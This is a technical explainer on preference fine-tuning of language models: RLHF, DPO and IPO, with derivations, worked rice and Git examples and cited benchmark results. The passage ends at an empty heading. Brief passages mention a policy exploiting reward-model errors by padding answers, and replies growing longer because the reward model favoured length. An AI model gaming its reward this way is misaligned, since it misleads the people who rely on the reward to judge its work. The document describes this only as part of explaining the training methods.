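# DPO, IPO and KTO: how they differ when no pairwise preferences are available

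## What do DPO, IPO and KTO learn from?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), identity preference optimisation (IPO) and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) use human judgements of a language model's replies to fine-tune it. This happens in post-training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a second model to predict the judgements, then trains the language model to write replies that the second model scores highly. DPO, IPO and KTO skip the second model and the reinforcement learning, and train the language model directly on a fixed dataset of judgements. DPO and IPO need judgements that compare two replies to the same prompt, while KTO needs only a judgement of a single reply. This makes KTO better suited to feedback from chatbot users, who usually get one reply at a time.

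### Pairs and single labels

Suppose someone asks a model whether cooked rice can go in the freezer. One reply reads "Yes. Cool it quickly, freeze it in flat bags and eat it within a month." Another reads "Rice is a staple food in many countries, and freezing is a popular way to preserve food." An annotator sees both and picks the first. The resulting record, called a preference pair, contains the prompt $x$, the chosen response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "winning" and "losing").

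Suppose someone asks how to undo the last commit in Git, a program that keeps the history of a software project. The model answers "Delete the project folder and download it again," and the user clicks a thumbs-down. The resulting record holds one prompt, one response and a single label, "undesirable". A dataset of such records is called unpaired data because a prompt in it need not have both a good and a bad response.

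The pair shows which reply the annotator preferred, but not whether either was good. If both replies about rice had been useless, the annotator would still have picked one, and the record would look the same. The Git reply got a thumbs-down because it fell below what that user would accept, but the record contains no better reply to compare it with. Someone with a pair can split it into two single labels by calling the chosen response good and the rejected one bad, though one or both labels may be wrong. Turning a single label into a pair requires obtaining a second response.

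People also disagree with each other. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024), which introduced IPO, therefore treats a preference as a probability, where the randomness comes from which person judges. If eight raters in ten would pick the freezing instructions, the probability is 0.8. A dataset with only one rater's choice records a 1 or a 0 instead, and the argument for IPO starts from this difference.

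The feedback these methods learn from need not come from humans. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF and post-training, Lambert says that most modern DPO uses preferences labelled by a strong model. He also describes a recipe in which nobody compares the two responses. The chosen response comes from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model of the same family with 0.6 billion. The argument for this recipe is that the gap between the two responses matters more than which models wrote them.

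### The policy and the reference model

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given everything that comes before it. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}),$$

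where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything in the response before it. Read this way, the model is a policy, the term in reinforcement learning for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here an action is a complete response. The probabilities are tiny: 200 tokens at a probability of one half each come to about $6\times10^{-61}$. Logarithms make them manageable, and they turn the product into a sum.

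Preference training usually starts from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In SFT, developers train the model to imitate example responses by raising the probability of each token given the prompt and the tokens before it. Liu and colleagues describe this as the step that establishes the ability to follow instructions. Because SFT only teaches the model to imitate, it can use good responses but not ones that received a thumbs-down.

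The SFT model then usually plays two parts. Developers go on training one copy, the policy $\pi$. They freeze another copy, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and measure against it how far the policy has drifted. For a single response the measure is the log-ratio,

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The log-ratio starts at zero, when the two copies are identical. If training makes the useful rice reply twice as likely, its log-ratio rises to about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and if training halves the reply's probability, the log-ratio falls to about −0.69. DPO and IPO subtract the rejected response's log-ratio from the chosen response's to get a margin, while KTO compares one response's log-ratio with a baseline.

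### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

All three methods are easiest to understand as alternatives to RLHF. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes the usual RLHF sequence. First, a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses the scores to update the language model's weights.

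A reward model gives each response a number, $r(x,y)$. The training data contain no numbers, only choices, so something has to connect the two. The usual connection is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference between two rewards:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

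Two responses with equal rewards each have a 0.5 probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the probability to 0.73, and a lead of three raises it to 0.95. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that the reward can be read as an Elo score, the chess rating in which the gap between two players is used to predict who wins. Training picks the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable, by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ averaged over the pairs. Adding 100 points to both rewards leaves their difference unchanged, so comparisons can only determine the rewards for a prompt up to a constant.

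With the reward model in hand, the second stage looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average reward of the responses the policy writes. The second is a penalty on drift. For one prompt, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio over responses sampled from the policy,

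$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

and the objective averages it over prompts. It is zero when policy and reference model agree and positive otherwise, even though the log-ratio of an individual response can be negative. The coefficient $\beta$ works as a price: how much reward the policy must gain to justify one more nat of drift. The samples in this average come from the policy as it currently stands and not from a stored dataset, so RLHF has to keep generating text while it trains. That is expensive. *Large Language Models* cites a case with 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing for SFT and 60 for the PPO stage, and even these figures leave out part of the cost of post-training. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine doing $10^{15}$ operations a second.)

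Drift is penalised mostly because the reward model only estimates what people want. It has learned from a limited set of responses and is trustworthy near them. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, says that one purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy within the range where the reward is valid. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the failure that otherwise follows, in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors. For instance, if annotators happened to favour longer answers, a policy trained only to maximise the reward might learn to pad its answers.

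The penalty also preserves variety. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the single top-scoring response to each prompt, even when many others are nearly as good. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) calls this distribution collapse and credits the KL penalty with preventing it. In the 2019 experiments on continuing a text in a given style, the researchers asked people to judge only style and also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

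### The optimal policy and the sum nobody can compute

The penalised objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Lambert goes through it in small steps. Fix one prompt, and let $w(y)=e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ stand for the reference model's probability of a response, scaled up or down according to reward. Since the KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's responses, both terms fit inside one expectation:

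$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=-\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log w(y)\big].$$

If the scaled values $w(y)$ summed to one over all responses, the expectation would be a KL divergence between the policy and $w$. They don't, so the next step is to divide them by their sum, the partition function:

$$Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad \pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

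The objective then equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})+\beta\log Z(x)$. The second term doesn't depend on the policy. The first is never above zero and reaches zero only when $\pi=\pi^{*}$, so $\pi^{*}$ is the optimal policy. *Aligning language models with human preferences* interprets RLHF as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence, and the optimal policy as the posterior.

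To see what $\beta$ does, suppose that only two replies to the rice question exist. The reference model gives the useful one a probability of 0.2 and the vague one 0.8, and their rewards are 2 and 1. With $\beta=1$, the scaled values are $0.2\times e^{2}\approx1.48$ and $0.8\times e^{1}\approx2.17$. Their sum, $Z(x)$, is about 3.65, and dividing by it gives new probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60. With $\beta=0.25$, the exponents become 8 and 4, and the useful reply's probability rises to about 0.93.

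| | Useful reply | Vague reply | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 2 | 1 | |
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Optimal policy, $\beta=1$ | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Optimal policy, $\beta=0.25$ | 0.93 | 0.07 | 1.27 |

With $\beta=1$, the better reply remains less likely than the worse one, because one point of reward is too small to outweigh the KL penalty for reversing the reference model's four-to-one preference. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.25 lets the policy move more than ten times as far from the reference model, as the KL column shows.

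With two replies, $Z(x)$ is a sum of two numbers, but for a real model it is a sum over every response the model could write. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens, and each would need its own probability and reward. Estimating $Z(x)$ by sampling is also hard. $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over responses from the reference model, and at $\beta=0.1$ one extra point of reward multiplies a response's weight by about 22,000. A rare, excellent response that the sample misses could therefore account for most of the total.

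PPO avoids the problem by never computing $\pi^{*}$. It repeatedly samples responses, scores them and shifts the policy slightly towards the better ones. Another solution is to compare two responses to the same prompt, because $Z(x)$ is the same for both and cancels in the ratio of their probabilities. In the small example, the odds of the useful reply against the vague one are one to four under the reference model, and the optimal policy multiplies those odds by $e^{(2-1)/\beta}$. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as a method in which the intractable constant cancels between the chosen and the rejected response. With only a single labelled response to a prompt, $Z(x)$ does not cancel.

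### The three methods and their present use

DPO, which Lambert dates to May 2023, learns from triples of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. IPO, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues posted in October 2023, uses the same triples but doesn't assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. KTO followed in February 2024 and learns from individual responses, each marked desirable or undesirable. Lambert recalls that it took until about the autumn of 2023 for people to find data and settings that worked for DPO, after which open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 brought many more researchers into post-training.

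In the published recipes of 2025 and 2026, DPO tends to be one step among several. *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting training data, names SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three key paradigms of modern post-training and says DPO typically follows SFT. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report, describes long distillation (training on the outputs of another model), a short DPO run, and then reinforcement learning interleaved with brief rounds of SFT. Lambert lists SmolLM 3 (July 2025) and Olmo 3 (November 2025), which used DPO on reasoning traces after SFT, and Liquid AI's LFM2 (November 2025), which used length-normalised DPO before a final pass of reinforcement learning. He thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, because most laboratories have the engineering resources for methods that can reach better results. He also thinks the choice among direct methods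 matters far less than the base model and the data. His list of recent recipes includes neither IPO nor KTO, but it does include a method that learns from single responses. For Nemotron 3 (December 2025), NVIDIA combined DPO with Binary Classifier Optimization, a loss that classifies each response separately as good or bad.

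## How does DPO learn from a pair of responses?

The formula for the optimal policy gives the policy that does best for a given reward under the KL penalty. DPO inverts this formula to find, for any policy, a reward that would make that policy optimal. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) fits this implied reward to people's recorded choices. Because the reward is written in terms of the policy, fitting it also trains the policy.

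### From the optimal policy to the loss

Taking the logarithm of the formula for $\pi^{*}$ and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The first term is $\beta$ times the response's log-ratio, which is easy to compute from the two models. The second contains the intractable $Z(x)$, which depends only on the prompt.

In the rice example, with $\beta=1$, the optimal policy raised the useful reply from 0.20 to 0.40 and lowered the vague one from 0.80 to 0.60. The log-ratios are about 0.70 and −0.30. Adding $\log Z(x)=\log 3.65\approx1.30$ to each gives 2 and 1, the rewards the example started with. Without $Z(x)$, we couldn't recover either reward, but we could still tell from the difference between the log-ratios that the useful reply's reward was one point higher.

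The Bradley-Terry model needs only that difference. Putting the expression for the reward into it gives

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\beta\log Z(x)\right),$$

and the two $\beta\log Z(x)$ terms cancel. They cancel because both responses answer the same prompt, and this is why DPO needs pairs. A thumbs-down on a single reply leaves one $\beta\log Z(x)$ in the expression with nothing to remove it, and replies to two different prompts leave the difference between two unknown constants. A ranking of several replies to one prompt would also work. Rafailov and colleagues derive that version from the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings, and $Z(x)$ cancels there too.

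So far $\pi^{*}$ has stood for an optimal policy that nobody has. The last step replaces it with the policy in training, $\pi$, and looks for the $\pi$ that makes the recorded choices most probable. As with a reward model, this means minimising the negative log-likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

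The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with $\beta$ times a log-ratio in place of each reward. For one pair, it is $-\log\sigma(\beta\times\text{margin})$. A program computes it by running both models over both responses and combining the four log-probabilities, without generating any text. Lambert adds that developers can calculate the frozen reference model's log-probabilities in advance, which cuts peak memory by about half.

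The derivation assumes that people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, which causes trouble when every recorded choice for a prompt goes the same way (the case that motivates IPO). It also assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution, although a real network can represent only some distributions. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) makes this second assumption explicit by stating that the analytical solution comes from optimising over the whole space of policies.

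### What one training step does

Write $\hat r(x,y)$ for the implied reward without the constant, that is, $\beta$ times the log-ratio. The gradient of the loss is then

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[w\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big],\qquad w=\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big).$$

This gradient follows from the chain rule, because the derivative of $-\log\sigma(u)$ is $-\sigma(-u)$. The reference model appears only inside the weight $w$, since its probabilities never change. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so each step pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down. The weight is the probability, under the implied reward, that the annotator picks the rejected response, so pairs that the implied reward orders wrongly count for more.

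Suppose $\beta=0.1$, the default in the original paper, and training has brought the chosen response's log-ratio to +2 nats and the rejected one's to −3. The policy is now about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to produce the chosen response, and about a twentieth as likely to produce the rejected one. The margin is 5 nats, and multiplying by $\beta$ gives 0.5. The implied probability of the recorded choice is $\sigma(0.5)\approx0.622$, the loss is $-\log 0.622\approx0.474$, and the weight is $1-0.622\approx0.378$. The same arithmetic gives the other rows below.

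| Margin (nats), with $\beta=0.1$ | Implied probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.378 | 0.974 | 0.622 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.622 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| 30 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

At this $\beta$, a margin of 5 nats amounts to only a weak preference. For an implied probability of 0.8, the policy needs a margin of about 13.9 nats. With $\beta=0.5$, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, 2.8 nats would be enough, so a higher $\beta$ lets the policy fit the same choices with less drift. The loss depends only on the margin, so log-ratios of −1 for the chosen response and −6 for the rejected one give the same loss as +2 and −3, even though in the first case the chosen response has become less likely than it was at the start.

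Rafailov and colleagues also tried a method without the weight, called unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones. When they asked the trained model to summarise forum posts, it repeated the word "when" over and over. A log-probability has no lower limit, so this kind of training can push rejected responses down indefinitely, and the damage spreads to other text. In DPO, the push weakens as the margin grows.

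### What a comparison leaves out

Comparisons determine the rewards for a prompt only up to a constant, and Rafailov and colleagues build a definition on this: two reward functions are equivalent if they differ only by some function $f(x)$ of the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same choices, because $f(x)$ cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. They also lead to the same optimal policy:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)+f(x))/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y')+f(x))/\beta}}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}},$$

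since the factor $e^{f(x)/\beta}$ multiplies the numerator and every term of the sum.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that every class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one that equals $\beta$ times the log-ratio of some policy, provided the reference model gives every response a probability above zero. Building the implied reward from log-ratios therefore doesn't limit which preferences DPO can represent. The reward in each class that has this form is the one for which $Z(x)=1$. There can't be two, because if two policies had implied rewards differing by $f(x)$, one policy's probabilities would be the other's multiplied by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$. Both sets must sum to one, so $f(x)$ has to be zero. In the rice example, the rewards 2 and 1 belong to the same class as 0.70 and −0.30, and DPO would learn the second pair.

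DPO does not learn whether a response is good in absolute terms. Suppose that a reward above zero means a user would be satisfied. With rewards of 2 and 1, both replies about rice are satisfactory, while with rewards of −98 and −99, both are terrible. The two cases predict the same choices and have the same optimal policy, so no number of comparisons between these replies could distinguish them. The sign of the implied reward doesn't help either, because a positive value means only that the policy makes a response more likely than the reference model does. Since probabilities sum to one, any policy that differs from the reference model must make some responses more likely and others less likely, even if all of them are useless.

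DPO ignores any constant added to the rewards of all responses to a prompt. This doesn't matter for RLHF's objective, because the policy has to give some response to every prompt, and only the relative merits of the possible responses affect which one it should give. Ignoring the constant also gives DPO an advantage over PPO, because DPO needs no baseline. In PPO, the constant doesn't change the best policy, but it can make the gradient estimates very noisy, so developers train an additional model to estimate it or subtract the reward of a human-written response as a baseline.

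### The original dialogue experiment

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on conversation with Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which contains 170,000 dialogues between a person and an automated assistant. Each dialogue ends with two replies written by a language model and a label showing which one a human preferred. No standard SFT model existed for this data, so they made one by training the open model Pythia-2.8B to imitate the chosen replies. They used it as both the reference model and the starting point for DPO. To compare new replies with the dataset's chosen replies on held-out, single-exchange dialogues, they showed GPT-4 both replies in random order and had it pick the more helpful one.

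DPO was the only computationally efficient method to improve on the dataset's chosen replies. It also matched or beat "best of 128", in which the imitation-trained model writes 128 replies to each question and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Best of 128 is a strong competitor, but generating that many replies makes it impractical.

The experiment provides weaker evidence about how DPO compares with reinforcement learning. The researchers took a publicly available model that others had trained with PPO on the same dataset, but found no prompt or sampling temperature (the setting for randomness) at which it beat the original Pythia-2.8B. They used best of 128 as a rough proxy for what PPO could achieve. They compared DPO directly with a working PPO model on a different task, summarising Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time,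 compared with 57% for PPO's, and human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons.

The check on GPT-4 as a judge also used summaries. In the comparisons between DPO and PPO, GPT-4 with the better of two prompts agreed with people 67% of the time, and people agreed with each other 65% of the time. Dialogue may be harder to judge. In one of the paper's samples, a user asks for help with an essay on the Civil Rights Movement. The dataset's reply asks what the user wants to write about. The DPO model's reply immediately gives a history that wrongly calls African Americans the dominant racial and ethnic group in the United States at the time. GPT-4 chose the DPO reply because it was more detailed.

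### DPO against reinforcement learning since 2025

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that DPO and RLHF end at the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards and the optimisation is exact. A reward model can't add information to the preferences it learned from, and may lose some. Yet in the comparisons they cite, from universities, companies and open-source developers, better results came from methods that train a reward model and then work online, with the policy generating new responses during training. DPO in its original form is offline, meaning that its responses come from a fixed dataset.

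Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, separated the loss from the source of the responses. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. For DPO, the model wrote several replies to a prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst to form a pair. In the offline version, the starting model wrote all the replies. In the online version, the current policy wrote them at every step. The researchers also trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a successor to PPO that scores each response against the average of a group of responses to the same prompt. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following that corrects for length, an early GPT-4 Turbo model judged the results:

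| Training | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 |
| DPO with new replies from an updated model every 10 steps | 81.6 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 75.2 |

Most of this gap comes from the age of the responses, not from the DPO loss. The pattern was similar but the differences were smaller on the Math500 mathematics benchmark, where offline DPO scored 53.7%, online DPO 58.7% and GRPO 58.1%. These results come from a single starting model. Replies to conversational prompts also grew longer during training because the reward model gave longer replies higher scores, so part of the improvement in conversation may reflect that bias.

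It is less clear whether online DPO beats GRPO. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models to reason before answering everyday requests. They got their best results from GRPO, though PPO and DPO on freshly sampled pairs also worked.

Researchers disagree about why online training helps. Swamy and colleagues ran online and offline training on summarisation with the same DPO optimiser, and found most support for the idea that judging a response is easier than writing one. On this account, a reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from the preferences, and online training searches only among policies that do well by that rule. Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, also credits the explicit preference model used in repeated rounds of DPO, and proposes training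 one first and distilling its judgements into the policy offline. But Lanchantin and colleagues' offline runs also used a reward model and still fell far behind online training. The reward model seems to help most when it continually scores the policy's current responses.

The theoretical equivalence also fails when the networks can't represent the true reward or the best policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that RLHF, offline DPO or online DPO can then perform best, depending on which network is too limited. The paper also constructs a case where RLHF needs far fewer samples than DPO because the reward is sparse, meaning that it depends on only a few features of a response.

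Results outside conversation are mixed. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared methods on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, using Qwen 2.5 models. At 1.5 billion parameters, a form of GRPO scored 58.0%, SFT on correct solutions 54.4% and offline DPO 49.1%. These differences almost disappeared on harder maths problems and on general tests. At 0.5 billion, DPO was slightly ahead of GRPO, by 34.0% to 32.5%. Li ran no online method at 7 billion. In *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), DPO beat GRPO at training a planner, with success rates of 0.21 and 0.18. The suggested reason is that the size of the rewards varied a lot between instructions, while DPO only had to rank plans for the same instruction. The gap is small, however, as DPO left 166 instructions unsolved and GRPO 175.

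Offline DPO remains easier and cheaper to run. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, attributes its main weakness to the data, because the policy can learn only from comparisons already collected. Generating new pairs during training removes that limit, but it again requires repeated sampling, which DPO was designed to avoid, and a reward model or another judge to label each new pair.

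## What does IPO change, and why?

DPO uses the Bradley-Terry model, which relates each recorded choice to the difference between two rewards and puts no upper limit on that difference. If one response wins every comparison, the best-fitting difference is infinite, and no KL penalty can keep the policy near the reference model. IPO replaces the reward with the probability that people prefer a response, which can't exceed one. Its loss sets a finite target for the margin between the chosen and rejected responses.

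### One objective for RLHF, DPO and IPO

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues start from an objective that contains preference probabilities and no rewards:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p^*(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $p^*(y\succ y'\mid x)$ is the share of people who would prefer $y$ to $y'$, and $\mu$ is the policy that generated the responses in the dataset. $\Psi$ (psi) can be any non-decreasing function that turns the chance of winning a comparison into a score, so a response's score never falls when more people prefer it. The coefficient $\tau$ has the same role as $\beta$ in RLHF.

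Suppose $\Psi$ is the log-odds, $\Psi(q)=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that $y$ beats $y'$ are $r(x,y)-r(x,y')$. Averaging over $y'$ leaves $r(x,y)$ minus the average reward of the dataset's responses to that prompt. That average doesn't depend on $y$, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The objective therefore has the same solution as RLHF, and so the same solution as DPO.

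Log-odds magnify small differences in probability near certainty. Raising a response's chance of being preferred from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 2.3 to its score, as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.91, so the policy is rewarded equally for both improvements.

IPO takes $\Psi$ to be the identity, $\Psi(q)=q$, so these two improvements are worth 0.41 and 0.009. The objective becomes the probability that the policy's response beats one from the dataset, minus the KL penalty. (Other methods share the abbreviation: in *IPO* (Garg, Singh and colleagues, 2025) it stands for Implicit Preference Optimization, in which a model judges its own responses and then trains on those judgements with DPO.)

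### When one response always wins

The Bradley-Terry model gives a probability of 1 only if the gap between the two rewards is infinite. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds by $e^{\text{gap}/\tau}$, which is then also infinite, so the losing response gets a probability of zero even if $\tau$ is 1,000. In DPO's loss, the same problem appears as a minimum that training can approach but never reach. The weight on a pair never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the margin wider.

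People rarely agree completely, but small samples can make it look as if they do. If 80% of people would pick the freezing instructions for rice, three raters will all pick them about half the time ($0.8^3\approx0.51$), and a single rater always produces a unanimous record. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) note in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that some public datasets have only one label per pair, including the Anthropic dialogues on which Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO. With such data, the policy that minimises DPO's loss doesn't depend on the reference model at any value of $\beta$.

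Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think that RLHF, though it learns from the same records, is protected from this failure by its imperfect reward model. Fitting unanimous choices perfectly would take infinite rewards, but developers regularise the reward model, which keeps the rewards finite. Suppose the rewards of two responses differ by three points, which implies a preference of 0.95. The optimal policy then multiplies the odds by about 20 with a KL coefficient of 1, but by only 2.7 with a coefficient of 3. The KL penalty still has an effect because the reward model underfits. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

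The same paper proves that DPO and RLHF share an optimal policy even when preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, as long as the best-fitting rewards are finite. That condition fails when the preference records are unanimous.

The argument applies to the policy that training would reach if it ran to the end, but real runs stop much earlier. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can limit the overfitting. Hu and colleagues likewise attribute DPO's remaining dependence on the reference model to constraints that the derivation leaves out, such as early stopping and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). DPO can therefore produce a sensible model, but the developer has to rely on the length of training as well as $\beta$ to control drift.

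### Deriving the IPO loss

Let $p^*(y\succ\mu\mid x)$ be the average probability that $y$ beats a response drawn from $\mu$. IPO's objective is the RLHF objective with this number as the reward, so the optimal policy has the familiar form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{p^*(y\succ\mu\mid x)/\tau}.$$

Write $s(y)$ for the log-ratio of a response. Subtracting the log-ratios of two responses to the same prompt cancels the partition function, as in DPO, and leaves

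$$s(y)-s(y')=\frac{p^*(y\succ\mu\mid x)-p^*(y'\succ\mu\mid x)}{\tau}.$$

Since two probabilities differ by at most one, the optimal policy's log-ratios for any two responses differ by at most $1/\tau$. Training could minimise the squared difference between the two sides of this equation if the right-hand side were known, but measuring it would require comparing each response with many others. The dataset contains only $I$, which is 1 if the rater preferred $y$ and 0 otherwise.

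Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that $I/\tau$ can replace the unknown target. This is surprising, because the average of $I$ for a given pair is the probability that $y$ beats $y'$, not the difference between their average win probabilities. The replacement works because, once the squares are expanded, only the product of the log-ratio difference and the target matters for the comparison. With $p_y$ short for $p^*(y\succ\mu\mid x)$, the two products have the same average:

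$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s(y)-s(y'))\,I\big]=\mathbb{E}[s(y)\,p_y]-\mathbb{E}[s(y')(1-p_{y'})]=\mathbb{E}[(2p_y-1)\,s(y)],$$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s(y)-s(y'))(p_y-p_{y'})\big]=2\,\mathbb{E}[s(y)\,p_y]-2\,\mathbb{E}[s(y)]\,\mathbb{E}[p_y]=\mathbb{E}[(2p_y-1)\,s(y)].$$

The last step uses $\mathbb{E}[p_y]=\tfrac12$, which holds because a policy compared against itself wins half the time. The proof also requires both responses to be drawn independently from the same policy, so it doesn't cover Lambert's recipe of pairing a large model's responses with a small one's.

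Each pair can be read in two orders. With the chosen response first, $I=1$ and the target is $1/\tau$. With the rejected response first, $I=0$ and the target is zero. Averaging the two squared errors for a margin $m$ gives

$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(m-\tfrac1\tau\big)^2+m^2\Big]=\Big(m-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2+\frac{1}{4\tau^2}.$$

Dropping the constant leaves the IPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right].$$

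With $\tau=0.1$, the target margin is 5 nats. The table gives the loss at several margins and compares the direction of the next step with DPO's.

| Margin (nats) | IPO loss | Effect of an IPO step | Effect of a DPO step |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 100 | Raises the margin | Raises the margin |
| 0 (start of training) | 25 | Raises the margin | Raises the margin |
| 5 | 0 | None | Raises the margin |
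| 30 | 625 | Lowers the margin | Raises the margin |

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses an equivalent form of the IPO loss in its code. Multiplying the squared error by $\tau$ and dropping constants gives $-m+\tau m^2$. Minimising the first term alone would be unlikelihood training, which widens the margin without limit. The second term adds a penalty that increases more with each further nat of margin.

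The loss has a unique minimum only if the policy that generated the dataset could produce every response that the reference model could. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a counterexample with three possible responses, where the data compare only the first two. The loss then fixes the ratio between those two probabilities but does not determine the third. Language-model datasets contain a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so much of the trained model's behaviour depends on how the network generalises.

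### The two-response example

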